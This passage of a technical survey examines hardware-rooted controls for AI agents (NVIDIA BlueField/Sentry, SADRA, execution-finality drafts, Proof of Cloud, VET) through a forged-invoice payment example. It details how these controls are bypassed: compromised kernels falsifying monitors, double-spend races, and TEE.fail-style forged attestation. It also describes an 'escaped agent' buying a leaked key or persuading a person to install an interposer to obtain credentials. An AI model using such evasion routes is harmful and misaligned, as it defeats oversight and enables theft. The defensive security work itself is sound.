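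| Passing data to another agent on the same host | No, if they use the host's memory or local files |
| Sending data over a separate InfiniBand network | No |

InfiniBand is a fast network that often links machines for AI training. According to WWT, a systems integrator, its traffic runs through cards other than the DPU, although Argus can get some information about it from the host's memory. NVIDIA's BlueField Astra moves management of the cards that link AI machines to the DPU, where NVIDIA says tenants can't reach it. But the tenants' data still moves through those other cards, so controlling their settings doesn't mean the DPU inspects each request.

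Storage is more complicated because a disk that looks local to the host may be network storage that the BlueField card presents as a standard device. Deletions on such a disk pass through the card, but if the card imitates a plain disk, it receives reads and writes of numbered blocks and would have to work out which file they belong to. DOCA Vault, which enforces rules about files, instead uses a file-sharing interface. Lockwood, who helped design one storage company's integration with the card, points out that Vault therefore doesn't cover object storage, where programs fetch stored items through web requests.

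Under NVIDIA's design rules, any path around the enforcement layer is an architectural defect, and security claims must state which paths they cover. A claim that something is "the only path to the model" does not establish that it is the only path out of the machine. An operator has to check separately for other paths out, including any spare network port.

### What Argus can learn from a hostile kernel

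Argus partly covers actions that stay on the host. *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security* explains that Argus identifies the host's version of Linux, then uses a map for that version to find the system's records in memory. From those records, it reconstructs which processes are running, which files they open and which connections they make. Argus needs no program on the host, and it can compare running software with known fingerprints.

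NVIDIA calls the host's memory "the authoritative source of truth" about activity on the machine. That is reasonable only if the kernel hasn't been compromised, because the kernel writes the records that Argus reads. A compromised kernel could probably hide a process or make one agent's process look like another's. Even when the records are accurate, Argus can report a deletion but can't undo it.

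Sentry can enforce a rule that no machine may pay an unregistered account even if the host's kernel is hostile, because the rule doesn't depend on which process sent the request. But it may not be able to enforce a rule that lets the invoicing agent use the bank and forbids the research agent on the same host, if Sentry relies on Argus to tell the two apart. An operator could avoid this problem by putting agents with different rights on different hosts.

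Argus would also be hard to combine with Airlock. A confidential virtual machine protects its memory from devices as well as from the host, so Argus probably could not read the agent's processes inside one.

### Encrypted requests and their keys

Agents normally reach banks and model providers over TLS. If the encrypted connection runs all the way from the agent to the bank, the card can read the destination address and the amount of data sent, but not the account number. It could restrict the agent to the bank's address, but it couldn't distinguish a payment to A from a payment to B.

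To read the request, the card has to be one end of the connection. The AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's October post describes Tower as a proxy that "terminates TLS", which would normally work as follows:

1. The agent's software opens an encrypted connection to what it takes to be the bank.
2. Tower answers with a certificate for the bank's name, issued by an authority that the company has told its machines to accept.
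3. Tower decrypts the request and applies the policy.
4. If the policy allows the request, Tower opens a second encrypted connection to the real bank and forwards it.

Tower then needs the temporary keys for both connections and the private key that goes with its certificate. If Tower handles the encryption on the card, the keys are also on the card, where the host can't reach them. The card's operating system can read every request in plain text, including any password the agent sends. A hostile host can reject Tower's certificate, but then it gets no connection.

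An older function of these cards only encrypts and decrypts packets, which saves the host some work. NVIDIA's *TLS Offload* describes how software on the host sets up the connection and chooses the keys. The host still decides what to send, and the card does not compare the contents with a policy.

Reading requests is also slower than forwarding them. NVIDIA claims that its cards enforce network and file policies at up to 800 gigabits per second. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports that Envoy, the open-source proxy on which NVIDIA built Tower, handled 13.6 gigabits per second on one core of a BlueField-3. It handled 6.6 before Tetrate moved the encryption into the card's hardware. These are vendors' figures for different cards and tasks, so they don't show how fast Tower is, but 800 gigabits per second is not a safe estimate for checks on decrypted requests.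 Payment orders are small enough that the slower speed would seldom matter.

### The published test covered OpenShell

NVIDIA ran an adversarial test in which agents tried to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. According to Biometric Update, the test consisted of ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and mistakenly approved one malformed proposal that contained write authority. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

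This result supports putting a fixed check behind a fallible AI reviewer, since the reviewer made the kind of mistake one would expect and the software caught it. But there was only one such mistake, and it involved a malformed proposal. If OpenShell rejected the proposal because of its format, the test gives little evidence about whether it would stop a well-formed policy that granted too much. The error rate of one in 416 is also hard to interpret, because it isn't clear how many of the other proposals were dangerous.

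Checking Sentry's main claim requires taking over the host's kernel and then trying to get a forbidden request past the card, but the test did not include this attack.

Trade press coverage in Infosecurity Magazine and Help Net Security reports what NVIDIA says about Sentry, without an outside evaluation. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* says it remains open whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent all unwanted behaviour, and notes that NVIDIA supplies both the machines and the system that monitors them. NVIDIA says more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, but that figure doesn't separate OpenShell users from Sentry users.

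### SADRA: a check at each end

SADRA has a much narrower job than Sentry, but far better evidence supports it. It protects shared memory in data centres, where programs on one machine use another machine's memory over a network. It is designed for an attacker who controls all the software on the hosts, including their kernels, so programmable network cards enforce the rules.

Rasifard and colleagues use three linked capabilities:

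*c*ₚ ↦ *c*꜀ ↦ *c*ᵣ

The card next to the memory stores the resource capability *c*ᵣ, which specifies who may use a region of that memory. The compute capability *c*꜀ passes some of those rights to the card on the requesting machine. The process capability *c*ₚ passes some of the rights in *c*꜀ to a single process, and the card protects *c*ₚ against forgery. Each step can narrow the rights but never widen them.

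When a process requests data, the first card checks that *c*ₚ is genuine, that it belongs to the process the hardware identifies as making the request, and that it covers this operation and this range of memory. The card then replaces *c*ₚ with *c*꜀ and forwards the request. The second card checks *c*꜀ against its own current records before it allows access.

Both checks are needed. The second card can't establish which process sent a request without trusting the sending host, and the first card may not yet have received notice that the rights were withdrawn. SADRA therefore handles withdrawal at the memory's end, where the second card sets a "fence" that immediately blocks every request depending on the withdrawn right. Outdated copies on other cards are harmless, and those cards remove them later. He and Yu's broker has no such fence, so it can briefly accept revoked certificates.

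Rasifard and colleagues present proofs of four properties, leaving the complete versions to a companion report: nobody can forge a capability, delegation never adds rights, withdrawal takes effect at the fence, and memory reserved for one process stays with that process. They also checked the formal model with SPIN, a program that searches a model's possible states for violations. The proofs concern the model and assume that every request passes both cards and that the cards work correctly, so a mistake in the circuits could still break the guarantee.

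The prototype reached 89.5 gigabits per second, against 90 to 91 without the checks. In a test with a recommendation system, it stayed within 1.8% of the unprotected speed while checking up to 1.42 million requests per second. The results were identical in all 48 paired runs, which shows that the checks didn't disturb the computation. Cleaning up 128 withdrawn capabilities took 528 nanoseconds.

SADRA can be this fast partly because its requests are simple. Each contains a capability, an operation and a range of memory, which fixed circuits can compare. An agent's request to a bank is encrypted and written in the bank's own format, so Tower needs a general-purpose proxy and a policy engine. That is a lot more code, which makes it much harder to meet Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism can be analysed completely.

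SADRA also shows the limits of a card at the sending end. Sentry can stop a request from leaving the agent's machine, but the card's copy of the supplier register may be out of date, and the card cannot control the request after it leaves. Under NVIDIA's own design rules, the system that performs a high-impact action should also check it. For a payment, that system is the bank or something directly in front of it.

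Neither system prevents misuse of a right that is still valid. If an attacker takes over a process with a valid capability, SADRA's cards accept any request from that process that stays within the limits.

### The invoice behind a network card

Suppose the company has put Sentry on the agent's machine, and the card is the machine's only connection to the outside. Tower decrypts requests to the bank and compares each account with a copy of the supplier register stored on the card. NVIDIA's general policy engine should support this rule, but the operator has to write it and keep the register up to date from a source that the agent's host can't change.

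If the forged notice deceives the model, the orchestrator requests a payment to account B and Tower refuses it. Without the register rule, the destination is permitted and the money goes to the thief, unless one of the classifiers flags the notice or the request. Tower also refuses the payment if a compromised orchestrator requests it, even without using the model.

An attacker who has compromised the host's kernel can disable OpenShell and falsify what Argus reads, but the rule on the card still applies. If the bank credential is on the host, the attacker can also copy it and try to smuggle it out inside a permitted request, such as a message to the model provider. If this works and the bank accepts the credential from any address, the attacker can pay account B from another computer. The company can prevent this by having the card insert the credential, or by having the bank accept orders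 only from the card.

As under AARM, a dishonest payment service could still pay account B after receiving an order for account A.

An attacker who gets the management password can change the register rule on the card and send €4,200 to B. Since the guide's setup uses one password for every card, the attacker could do the same to every other agent behind those cards.

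## Execution-finality drafts: checking authority in isolated hardware at the point of effect

A rule on Sentry's card can stop a payment to account B from leaving the agent's machine, but the card cannot control an approved order after it leaves. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) proposes putting the last check where the action takes effect. Until that check succeeds, a payment is only a proposal, even if a model has requested it and a policy engine has approved it.

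The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it. Sangam Das, who signs as an independent inventor, lists more than twenty related drafts that apply the same idea to mobile networks, data protection and other fields. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving AI Interoperability under Article 6(7)* (Das, 2026) applies it to phone assistants. The IETF's page lists that draft as an individual submission with no publication stream. The main draft also lists six pending patent applications and sets no licensing terms, so a company that builds the design may need a licence.

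### From proposal to effect

The main draft has its own vocabulary:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Candidate Act | A proposed action with its exact parameters |
| Non-Effective State | The action exists as data but can't yet change anything outside |
| Protected Enforcement Domain | The decision point, running in a protected component |
| Finality authority | A permit for one action at one sink |
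| Finality Sink | The enforcement point where the action would take effect |

With "validator" as a shorter name for the protected component, the invoice would go through these steps:

1. The orchestrator submits the payment, including the amount and account. It lacks something essential, such as the bank credential, so it can't pay yet.
2. The validator checks the payment against policy. It can also consider where the instruction came from and whether the agent's software passed attestation.
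3. The validator records evidence of its decision, either before it issues the permit or in the same step.
4. The validator issues a permit for this payment.
5. The sink computes a hash of the payment it is about to make and compares it with the permit. It also checks that the permit is for this sink, has not expired, and predates no change of policy or revocation.
6. In one indivisible step, the sink marks the permit as used and makes the payment.

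In simplified form, the permit is:

*F* = Sign(Hash(*a*), *evidence*, *scope*, *sink*, *nonce*, *epochs*, *expiry*)

Here *a* is the payment, and *epochs* are version numbers for the policy and the revocation state. A thief who copies *F* can't use it, because the sender must also prove that it holds a separate key, as in ACLE-MCP.

The certificate in He and Yu's design contains much of the same information, but only their broker reads it, and the target accepts whatever the broker sends. In Das's design, the target can refuse, for example if someone has changed the account after step 4 and the hash no longer matches.

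*Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026) adds that attesting the agent's environment can't replace this check, because attested software can still act on the forged notice.

### How much of it is hardware

The main draft describes its architecture as hardware-rooted, but it also lets the validator run as a protected operating system service. The companion draft on attestation explicitly makes hardware optional and allows enforcement by a kernel, a hypervisor or an ordinary gateway. An operator could therefore follow the drafts and still have the host operating system in the TCB. To remove it, both the validator and the sink must run in isolated components, such as a DPU or an HSM that can apply rules.

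The sink can also be placed at different points. In Das's example of a customer refund, it may be at the program that dispatches tool calls or at the payment interface. Only a sink at the bank, or directly in front of it, can catch a tool server that switches the account.

The reference implementation used no isolated hardware. Das wrote it in Python and ran it on an ordinary Linux machine with an Intel processor. The validator, the permit's holder and the sink are all objects in the same program, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could alter any of them. The holder's key is in ordinary memory, and the attestation result is just an input value.

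All 58 of Das's tests passed, including those for changed parameters, expired permits, policy updates and permits presented to the wrong sink. The whole sequence took a median of 0.39 milliseconds, without network delays or a real payment. The code is public, but the draft reports no tests by anyone else, and Das warns that the results don't establish the speed or isolation of a hardware version. The results are good evidence that the sequence can work as described, but they provide no evidence that it stays secure when the host is hostile.

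### Finding the routes and comparing the actions

A sink protects only the paths that lead through it. Das requires implementers to consider every other path to the same effect, such as a shell command or direct database access, but leaves them to find those paths. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers a method for finding them.

They start from the lasting effect, here a change in the bank's ledger, and work backwards to every screen, command, script and program interface that can cause it. The result is a map of routes. For a set of checkpoints *K*, every path *π* from an entry *u* to the ledger *d* must satisfy:

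*π* ∩ *K* ≠ ∅

In other words, removing the checkpoints from the map must leave no path from *u* to *d*. Zhu and Wang built a map with 60 routes, covering 12 kinds of action through five interfaces, and made 24 faulty versions of it, five of which contained a path around the checkpoint. Their software rejected all 24. But it can't find a route that nobody listed, so a payroll program left off the map could still pay B.

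The sink also has to treat equivalent requests as the same action. One interface might give the amount as "4,200.00" and another as 420000 cents. If the sink hashes the raw requests, the same payment produces two different hashes, and the sink refuses a legitimate order. Converting requests to a common format before hashing prevents this, but a conversion that drops the account number is worse than none, because payments to A and B then produce the same hash and a permit for one works for the other.

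Zhu and Wang therefore convert each request into a fixed set of ten fields, including the operation, recipient and quantity. The conversion must fill in any default values before the policy check. A permit works only on the route the system issued it for, even if another route produces identical fields, because the other route might interpret the original request differently. Trying a permit on the wrong route cancels it. Their converters accept only structured requests, so an agent with a free-form shell would need a restricted set of commands.

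Das leaves the exact normal form to each protocol. This is a large gap because the whole design depends on comparing hashes, and that comparison is only as reliable as the conversion to the normal form.

### How two simultaneous requests can pay twice

Suppose the orchestrator sends the same valid permit for supplier A's invoice to the sink twice at almost the same moment. If checking the permit and marking it as used are separate steps, this can happen:

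| Time | Request 1 | Request 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sink finds the permit unused | |
| 2 | | Sink finds the permit unused |
| 3 | Sink pays €4,200 | |
| 4 | | Sink pays €4,200 |
| 5 | Sink marks the permit as used | |
| 6 | | Sink marks the permit as used |

Both checks were correct when they ran, but the company has paid €8,400. If the sink instead checks the permit, marks it as used and pays in one atomic step, so that no other request can act in between, the permit is already marked as used when the sink checks it for request 2.

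That still isn't enough if the orchestrator obtains two permits for the invoice, one for the bank's website and one for its programming interface. Each permit is unused, so an atomic check of the permit alone would accept both. Zhu and Wang give both permits a common key:

*k* = Hash(*task*, *request*)

The sink uses up *k* together with the permit, so the second permit fails. A hostile orchestrator could give the second request a new identifier and get a different *k*. Each permit therefore also contains the version of the affected record and a fingerprint of all the actions committed so far. The first payment changes both, so a second permit issued before that payment is out of date. If the orchestrator asks for the second permit after the first payment, the policy itself has to reject the request because the invoice is no longer open.

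Any other action committed in the meantime also changes the fingerprint, so this protection may force a busy system to request new permits repeatedly. Zhu and Wang do not include availability among their goals.

They prove that at most one payment goes through for each *k*, but the proof assumes that the sink can perform the atomic step. In a simulation, they replayed 12 used permits and tried 12 fresh permits for requests that had already succeeded. Each trial left exactly one effect. They have kept the code and results private, so outsiders can't repeat these tests. Das gives more direct evidence on simultaneous requests. The test program made 100 attempts to use one permit across 16 parallel threads, and exactly one succeeded.

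A real payment is harder if the sink is the company's own device, because one atomic step can't easily cover both the device's memory and the bank's ledger. Das's code marks the permit as used and then acts. If it crashes between the two, nobody can tell from the permit whether the payment happened. One of the remedies Das suggests is to give the bank an identifier that it will process only once.

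Zhu and Wang add a third outcome, "indeterminate", for cases where the payment may have gone through but no valid receipt arrived. The company then has to ask the bank what happened instead of submitting the payment again.

### Who can change the isolated device

Someone has to maintain the sink, and that party may be able to cause the payment alone. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a signing appliance. Party C controls the commands, party B controls the check and the ordinary signer, and party A controls updates and maintenance. The ordinary route needs both C and B. But A can install maintenance firmware that signs without the check, so the smallest groups able to produce a signature are:

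{C, B} and {A}

The ten-step method finds both groups, while a diagram of the normal workflow would show only the first. The method identifies who controls each step of every route, including maintenance routes, and then discards any group that contains a smaller sufficient one.

The method also tests for four ways a party might be able to defeat a check: changing its rules, supplying everything it needs to authorise an action, switching it off, or going around it. The second is especially relevant to isolated hardware. In one case, an HSM decides entirely on credentials and approvals that its client supplies, so the client can always obtain authorisation, even though the HSM is a separate device under separate control. Adding a condition that only the HSM's controller can satisfy prevents this.

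Wu and colleagues also analysed a protocol from Havenlon, the company they work for. The ordinary route to the protected action needs five separate trust domains, but a route that replaces a certificate needs only three, the smallest number known. Control of the Linux system alone is not enough to reach the action. They do not establish whether a deployed device has a route around the final check, and the analysis does not certify the firmware in any device. An outside team would have to examine that firmware before a customer could rely on the result.

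### What the sink has to understand and be told

The main strength of Das's design is that the sink only has to convert an order into a fixed form, compare a hash and a few other values, and use up the permit. This is much simpler than running a general policy engine, so the sink is more likely to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse the check completely. It also catches a substitution anywhere between the validator and the sink, even if no one knows which component made the change.

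But the sink has to interpret the order the bank will actually execute, or it has the same weakness as a device that signs a hash it can't interpret. Bank formats are complicated, so the code that reads them would probably be the largest part of the sink.

The sink also doesn't judge whether a payment is right. If the validator issues a permit for account B, the sink will find that everything matches and pay B. Das calls the sink's verification independent, but it protects against changes after the validator's decision, not against a bad decision. For the guarantee that policy permitted every payment, the trusted set is at least:

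*T* = {validator, sink, permit keys, sources of facts, update controllers, hardware}

The validator takes facts from sources such as the supplier register, as in He and Yu's design, and whatever it uses to determine where an instruction came from. An attacker on the agent's host can falsify any of these facts that reach the validator through that host.

A bank would have to support all this before it could act as the sink. Until then, a company could place its own isolated device in front of the bank and have the bank accept requests only from that device, much like He and Yu's broker. This seems more practical because it would remove the host from the final check without waiting for banks to agree on a standard, though the bank would still pay anyone who got hold of the device's credential.

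### The invoice with an isolated sink

Suppose the validator and the sink run on separate isolated devices. The sink holds the only bank credential, and the validator receives the supplier register by a route that the agent's host can't alter.

If the forged notice deceives the model, the validator still issues no permit, because account B isn't in the register. The operator has to write the rule that checks the register. The policy in Das's tests limits the amount and names the payment system as the destination, but it doesn't list the accounts that may receive money. With a limit of €5,000, a policy like that would approve the payment to B.

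If a compromised orchestrator requests a permit for a payment to A and then submits a payment to B, the hashes differ and the sink refuses it. Submitting the correct payment twice doesn't work either, provided the sink's check is atomic and the bank processes each identifier only once. The orchestrator can still delay the payment to the supplier.

If a tool server between the validator and the sink switches the account, the sink refuses the changed payment. But a payment service that receives the order after the sink could still send the money to B. The bank would have to compare the order with the permit to prevent that.

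An attacker who controls the agent's host operating system can do no more than a hostile orchestrator, because the register, the permit keys and the bank credential are not on that host. If the company had run the validator as a service there, as the drafts allow, the attacker could issue a genuine permit for B and the isolated sink would accept it.

Whoever controls the sink's updates could install firmware that skips the comparison and uses the bank credential to send €4,200 to B, without a forged notice or a permit.

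## Memory-bus attacks: what follows when the hardware anchor fails

An attacker who can't change the software in a protected component may still attack the hardware it runs on. ACLE-MCP, Airlock and the Agent Authenticator's level AL3 all assume that a processor keeps its attestation key secret. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on Intel and AMD server processors that undermine this assumption when the attacker can open the machine.

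All three attacks use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot. It gives the attacker access to the memory bus, which carries data between the processor and its memory. The processor encrypts protected data before sending it over the bus, but on these servers the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can therefore recognise repeated values and sometimes deduce a secret from them. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls this a step back from Intel's earlier design for PCs. Intel made the change to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

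### What each attack obtained

Intel's SGX protects selected parts of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the current version of SEV, protect whole virtual machines. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Intel processors | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
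| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Limited physical access | Physical access | Physical access and control of the host's kernel |
| Result | Reading and writing SGX-protected memory | An SGX attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and the figure for its price comes from KU Leuven. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University did most of the work on WireTap and TEE.fail. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* gives WireTap's cost, and Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail also requires a compromised kernel.

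Battering RAM interferes with memory accesses, while the other two attacks only observe the bus. According to TU Graz's talk announcement *Past the Perimeter* (2026), Battering RAM also defeats the firmware defences that manufacturers introduced after BadRAM, an earlier attack by the same researchers.

TEE.fail matters most for new systems because it works on DDR5. Earlier research had put the cost of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000, which made such attacks seem unlikely outside a laboratory. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts. They extracted the provisioning certification key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, from Intel machines. Intel rated these machines "UpToDate", so a verifier that required the latest patches would still have accepted them.

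The researchers then tried the keys against real services. BuilderNet, part of the infrastructure around the Ethereum blockchain, uses TDX so that its users do not have to trust the operators. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. They also ran a language-model service outside any TEE and still passed NVIDIA's attestation for protected graphics processors by presenting evidence from a different computer.

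### Sending a payment credential to the wrong machine

Suppose a company keeps its bank credential away from the agent and releases it only to a confidential virtual machine running the supplier-register rule. An ordinary release has four steps:

1. The virtual machine creates a key pair (*pk*, *sk*) and keeps the private half, *sk*.
2. The hardware signs a report, *Q* = Sign(*ak*, *m*, Hash(*pk*), *nonce*). Here *ak* is the attestation key, *m* is the fingerprint of the software, and *nonce* is a fresh number from the company.
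3. The company's verifier checks that the signature leads back to Intel, that *m* is the expected fingerprint, and that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. The company encrypts the credential with *pk* and sends it.

The company concludes that only the approved software can decrypt the credential, because genuine hardware would put Hash(*pk*) next to *m* only if software with that fingerprint requested it.

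A thief with a stolen provisioning key can work on an ordinary computer. The thief creates a key pair (*pk′*, *sk′*) and an attestation key *ak′*, uses the stolen key to vouch for *ak′*, and signs:

*Q′* = Sign(*ak′*, *m*, Hash(*pk′*), *nonce*)

The fingerprint *m* is correct because the thief copied it from the approved software, which isn't running anywhere. All the checks in step 3 succeed, so the company encrypts its credential for the thief. The thief can then send €4,200 to account B with no register rule to block the payment.

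The verifier's log looks the same as it would after an honest release, apart from details such as the processor's identity. Nothing in it shows where the credential went. If the company later learns of the theft, repairing the server won't help because the thief has a copy, so the bank has to cancel the credential.

Protecting the attestation keys better would not be enough either, because attackers can extract other keys directly. Chuang and colleagues took a private key from a program on Secret, a blockchain with confidential contracts. That gave them the master key shared by all the machines validating transactions, so one badly guarded machine exposed the whole network. A bank credential that a company copies to a hundred confidential machines would have the same problem. On AMD processors, the team recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential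 virtual machine. A payment-signing key kept in such a machine could leak without anyone forging an attestation.

### Why an escaped agent is in a different position

The attacks require someone to install a device in the server, which rules out some of the attackers that confidential computing is supposed to stop.

| Attacker | Can reach the memory bus | Can control the host's kernel | Effect of TEE.fail |
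|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the machine | Yes | Yes | Can extract keys |
| Cloud technician | Yes | Only with further access | Can extract keys with that access |
| Remote cloud administrator | No | Yes | Can't carry out the attack |
| Escaped agent | No | Possibly | Can't carry out the attack |

The hardware may therefore still protect a credential that is already inside a genuine confidential machine from an escaped agent, unless the agent persuades a person to install the interposer. It does not protect the credential from the machine's owner. A company that adopted confidential computing only to contain its agents has therefore lost much less protection than one that adopted it to avoid trusting its host.

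This separation is less complete for credentials the company has not yet released. Chuang and colleagues point out that a leaked key can sign false reports on any processor. Someone could extract a key from their own server and publish or sell it. An agent that controlled a host could then use the key to answer the company's attestation request and receive the credential, without touching any hardware. The company could prevent this by accepting reports only from specific processors that it knows are in a safe place.

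In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* described a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which are older than the AMD chips in the TEE.fail tests. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's built-in security processor and extracted the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Updating the firmware may not restore trust in such a chip, because the secret stays the same. If an agent that controls the host's kernel can get enough access to carry out this attack, it poses the same threat to attestation on those chips as the owner does.

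*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) also cites attacks in which a malicious hypervisor extracted secrets from a protected virtual machine's memory. So the argument that agents can't reach the bus applies to the three attacks of 2025, but it doesn't show that confidential hardware will withstand every agent. None of the three attacks targeted Arm's CCA, which Airlock relies on.

### The manufacturers' reply

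Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the protection their products promise. In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel said it had described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. It declined to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD plans no mitigations, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

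The manufacturers are right that they had excluded physical attacks, and a company that rents from a large cloud provider may find that acceptable. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google protect their buildings and supply chains very well, though it is unclear whether governments could compel them to attack their own machines. The exclusion is harder to accept for services that let anyone contribute a server from anywhere. Chuang and colleagues object that many such services use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the operator. For these services, the exclusion leaves out the main threat, which is an operator with physical access.

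Intel offers a partial defence on 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, where customers can switch on a memory integrity check that makes attacks like Battering RAM harder. The check would probably do little against an attacker who only watches the bus, because that attacker changes nothing. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't fix the encryption on existing processors with an update, and they expect the attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

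### Proof of Cloud: showing which building the machine is in

If a processor is secure only when attackers can't physically reach it, the verifier needs evidence that access to it is restricted. Ordinary attestation doesn't provide this evidence, so a genuine report could come from a guarded data centre or a private home.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's attestation with evidence from a TPM that the cloud provider has certified as being in its data centre. In the stronger of their two versions, a customer rents a whole physical server:

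1. At start-up, the server's TPM records fingerprints of the firmware, the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, which is a program that does a TPM's job for a virtual machine.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those fingerprints match an approved state.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of that key in its own attestation report.
4. The verifier checks both signatures, the freshness of the evidence, the hash and the provider's certificate. It also checks that the two records of the virtual machine's software agree.

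These checks guard against what the paper calls a mix-and-match attack. A dishonest operator runs the confidential machine at home and forwards every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud. Each piece of evidence is genuine, but the pieces come from different computers. The provider's certificate and the processor's unique number identify a particular server, which software fingerprints can't do because servers running the same software produce the same fingerprints.

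The paper includes a proof that an attacker who controls all the host's software can't make a verifier accept a false location. The researchers also built a prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and report that the extra checks added little time to ordinary attestation. AMD's processors don't yet provide all the measurements the scheme needs.

The proof rests on demanding assumptions. The provider must certify only TPMs in its own data centres, keep attackers away from the hardware and not tamper with it. The server must arrive uncompromised, and the provider must erase the server's keys when it leaves. The proof does not cover unknown hardware flaws. In the weaker version, for ordinary rented virtual machines, the provider also runs the virtual TPM, so the evidence depends largely on the provider's honesty.

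Rezabek and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't forge hardware signatures, but TEE.fail makes this possible. A thief with a key taken from a server at home could rent a genuine cloud server, obtain real TPM evidence from it, and forge a processor report with matching measurements and key hash. The comparisons in step 4 would probably succeed. To catch the forgery, the verifier would need to know that the processor number in the report doesn't belong to the provider. Rezabek and colleagues mention that providers could publish lists of their processors, and Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting only listed ones. Such a list seems essential now that attestation keys have leaked, and it would also stop the agent with a purchased key.

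Relying on Proof of Cloud to protect the payment credential means also trusting the provider's physical security. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain from an attack. That argument is reasonable for a large company's policy, but weaker for a single employee who could steal a valuable credential and doesn't expect to be caught.

### VET: proofs that need no trusted processor

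*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the host may be entirely malicious. It mentions developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous agents for profit. In VET (verifiable execution traces), an identity document lists the agent's model, tools and other components, and specifies how to prove that each one produced a given output. A verifier can then check an output against the document, whoever runs the host.

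Some of the proof methods still depend on a TEE. One is a TEE proxy, a protected program that relays requests and certifies the replies. If its attestation key leaks, an attacker can certify invented replies. Two other methods don't inherently need trusted hardware:

- A Web Proof is a record of an encrypted web connection that a third party, the notary, has certified. It can show that a particular reply came from a model provider without revealing the password used to request it. The notary takes over some of the trust that the processor had, and if the notary itself relies on a TEE, the dependence returns.
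- A succinct cryptographic proof shows mathematically that a program produced a particular output. The method can be applied to a model that runs on the host itself, but the cost grows with the complexity of the computation, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

Grigor and colleagues recommend Web Proofs for requests that involve secrets. In their tests, these requests usually took less than three times as long as direct ones, which would be tolerable for an invoice. They recommend the faster TEE proxy for public data such as prices, and they combined both methods in a trading agent called VeriTrade. But public data can still be risky when an agent acts on it, because a false price can lead to a bad trade.

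VET assumes that outside services, including the model provider, behave as specified and don't collude with the host. It doesn't stop the host from delaying or withholding results. According to the paper, VET authenticates an agent's outputs but doesn't yet make the agent independent of its host.

VET also doesn't solve the problem of releasing a credential. Proving what the agent did doesn't give the company a safe place to keep a password, and a host that has the bank credential can pay account B without producing a proof. To prevent this, the bank, or a device in front of it, would have to refuse payments without a valid trace. Even then, a deceived model would produce a genuine trace, so the bank would still have to check the supplier register.
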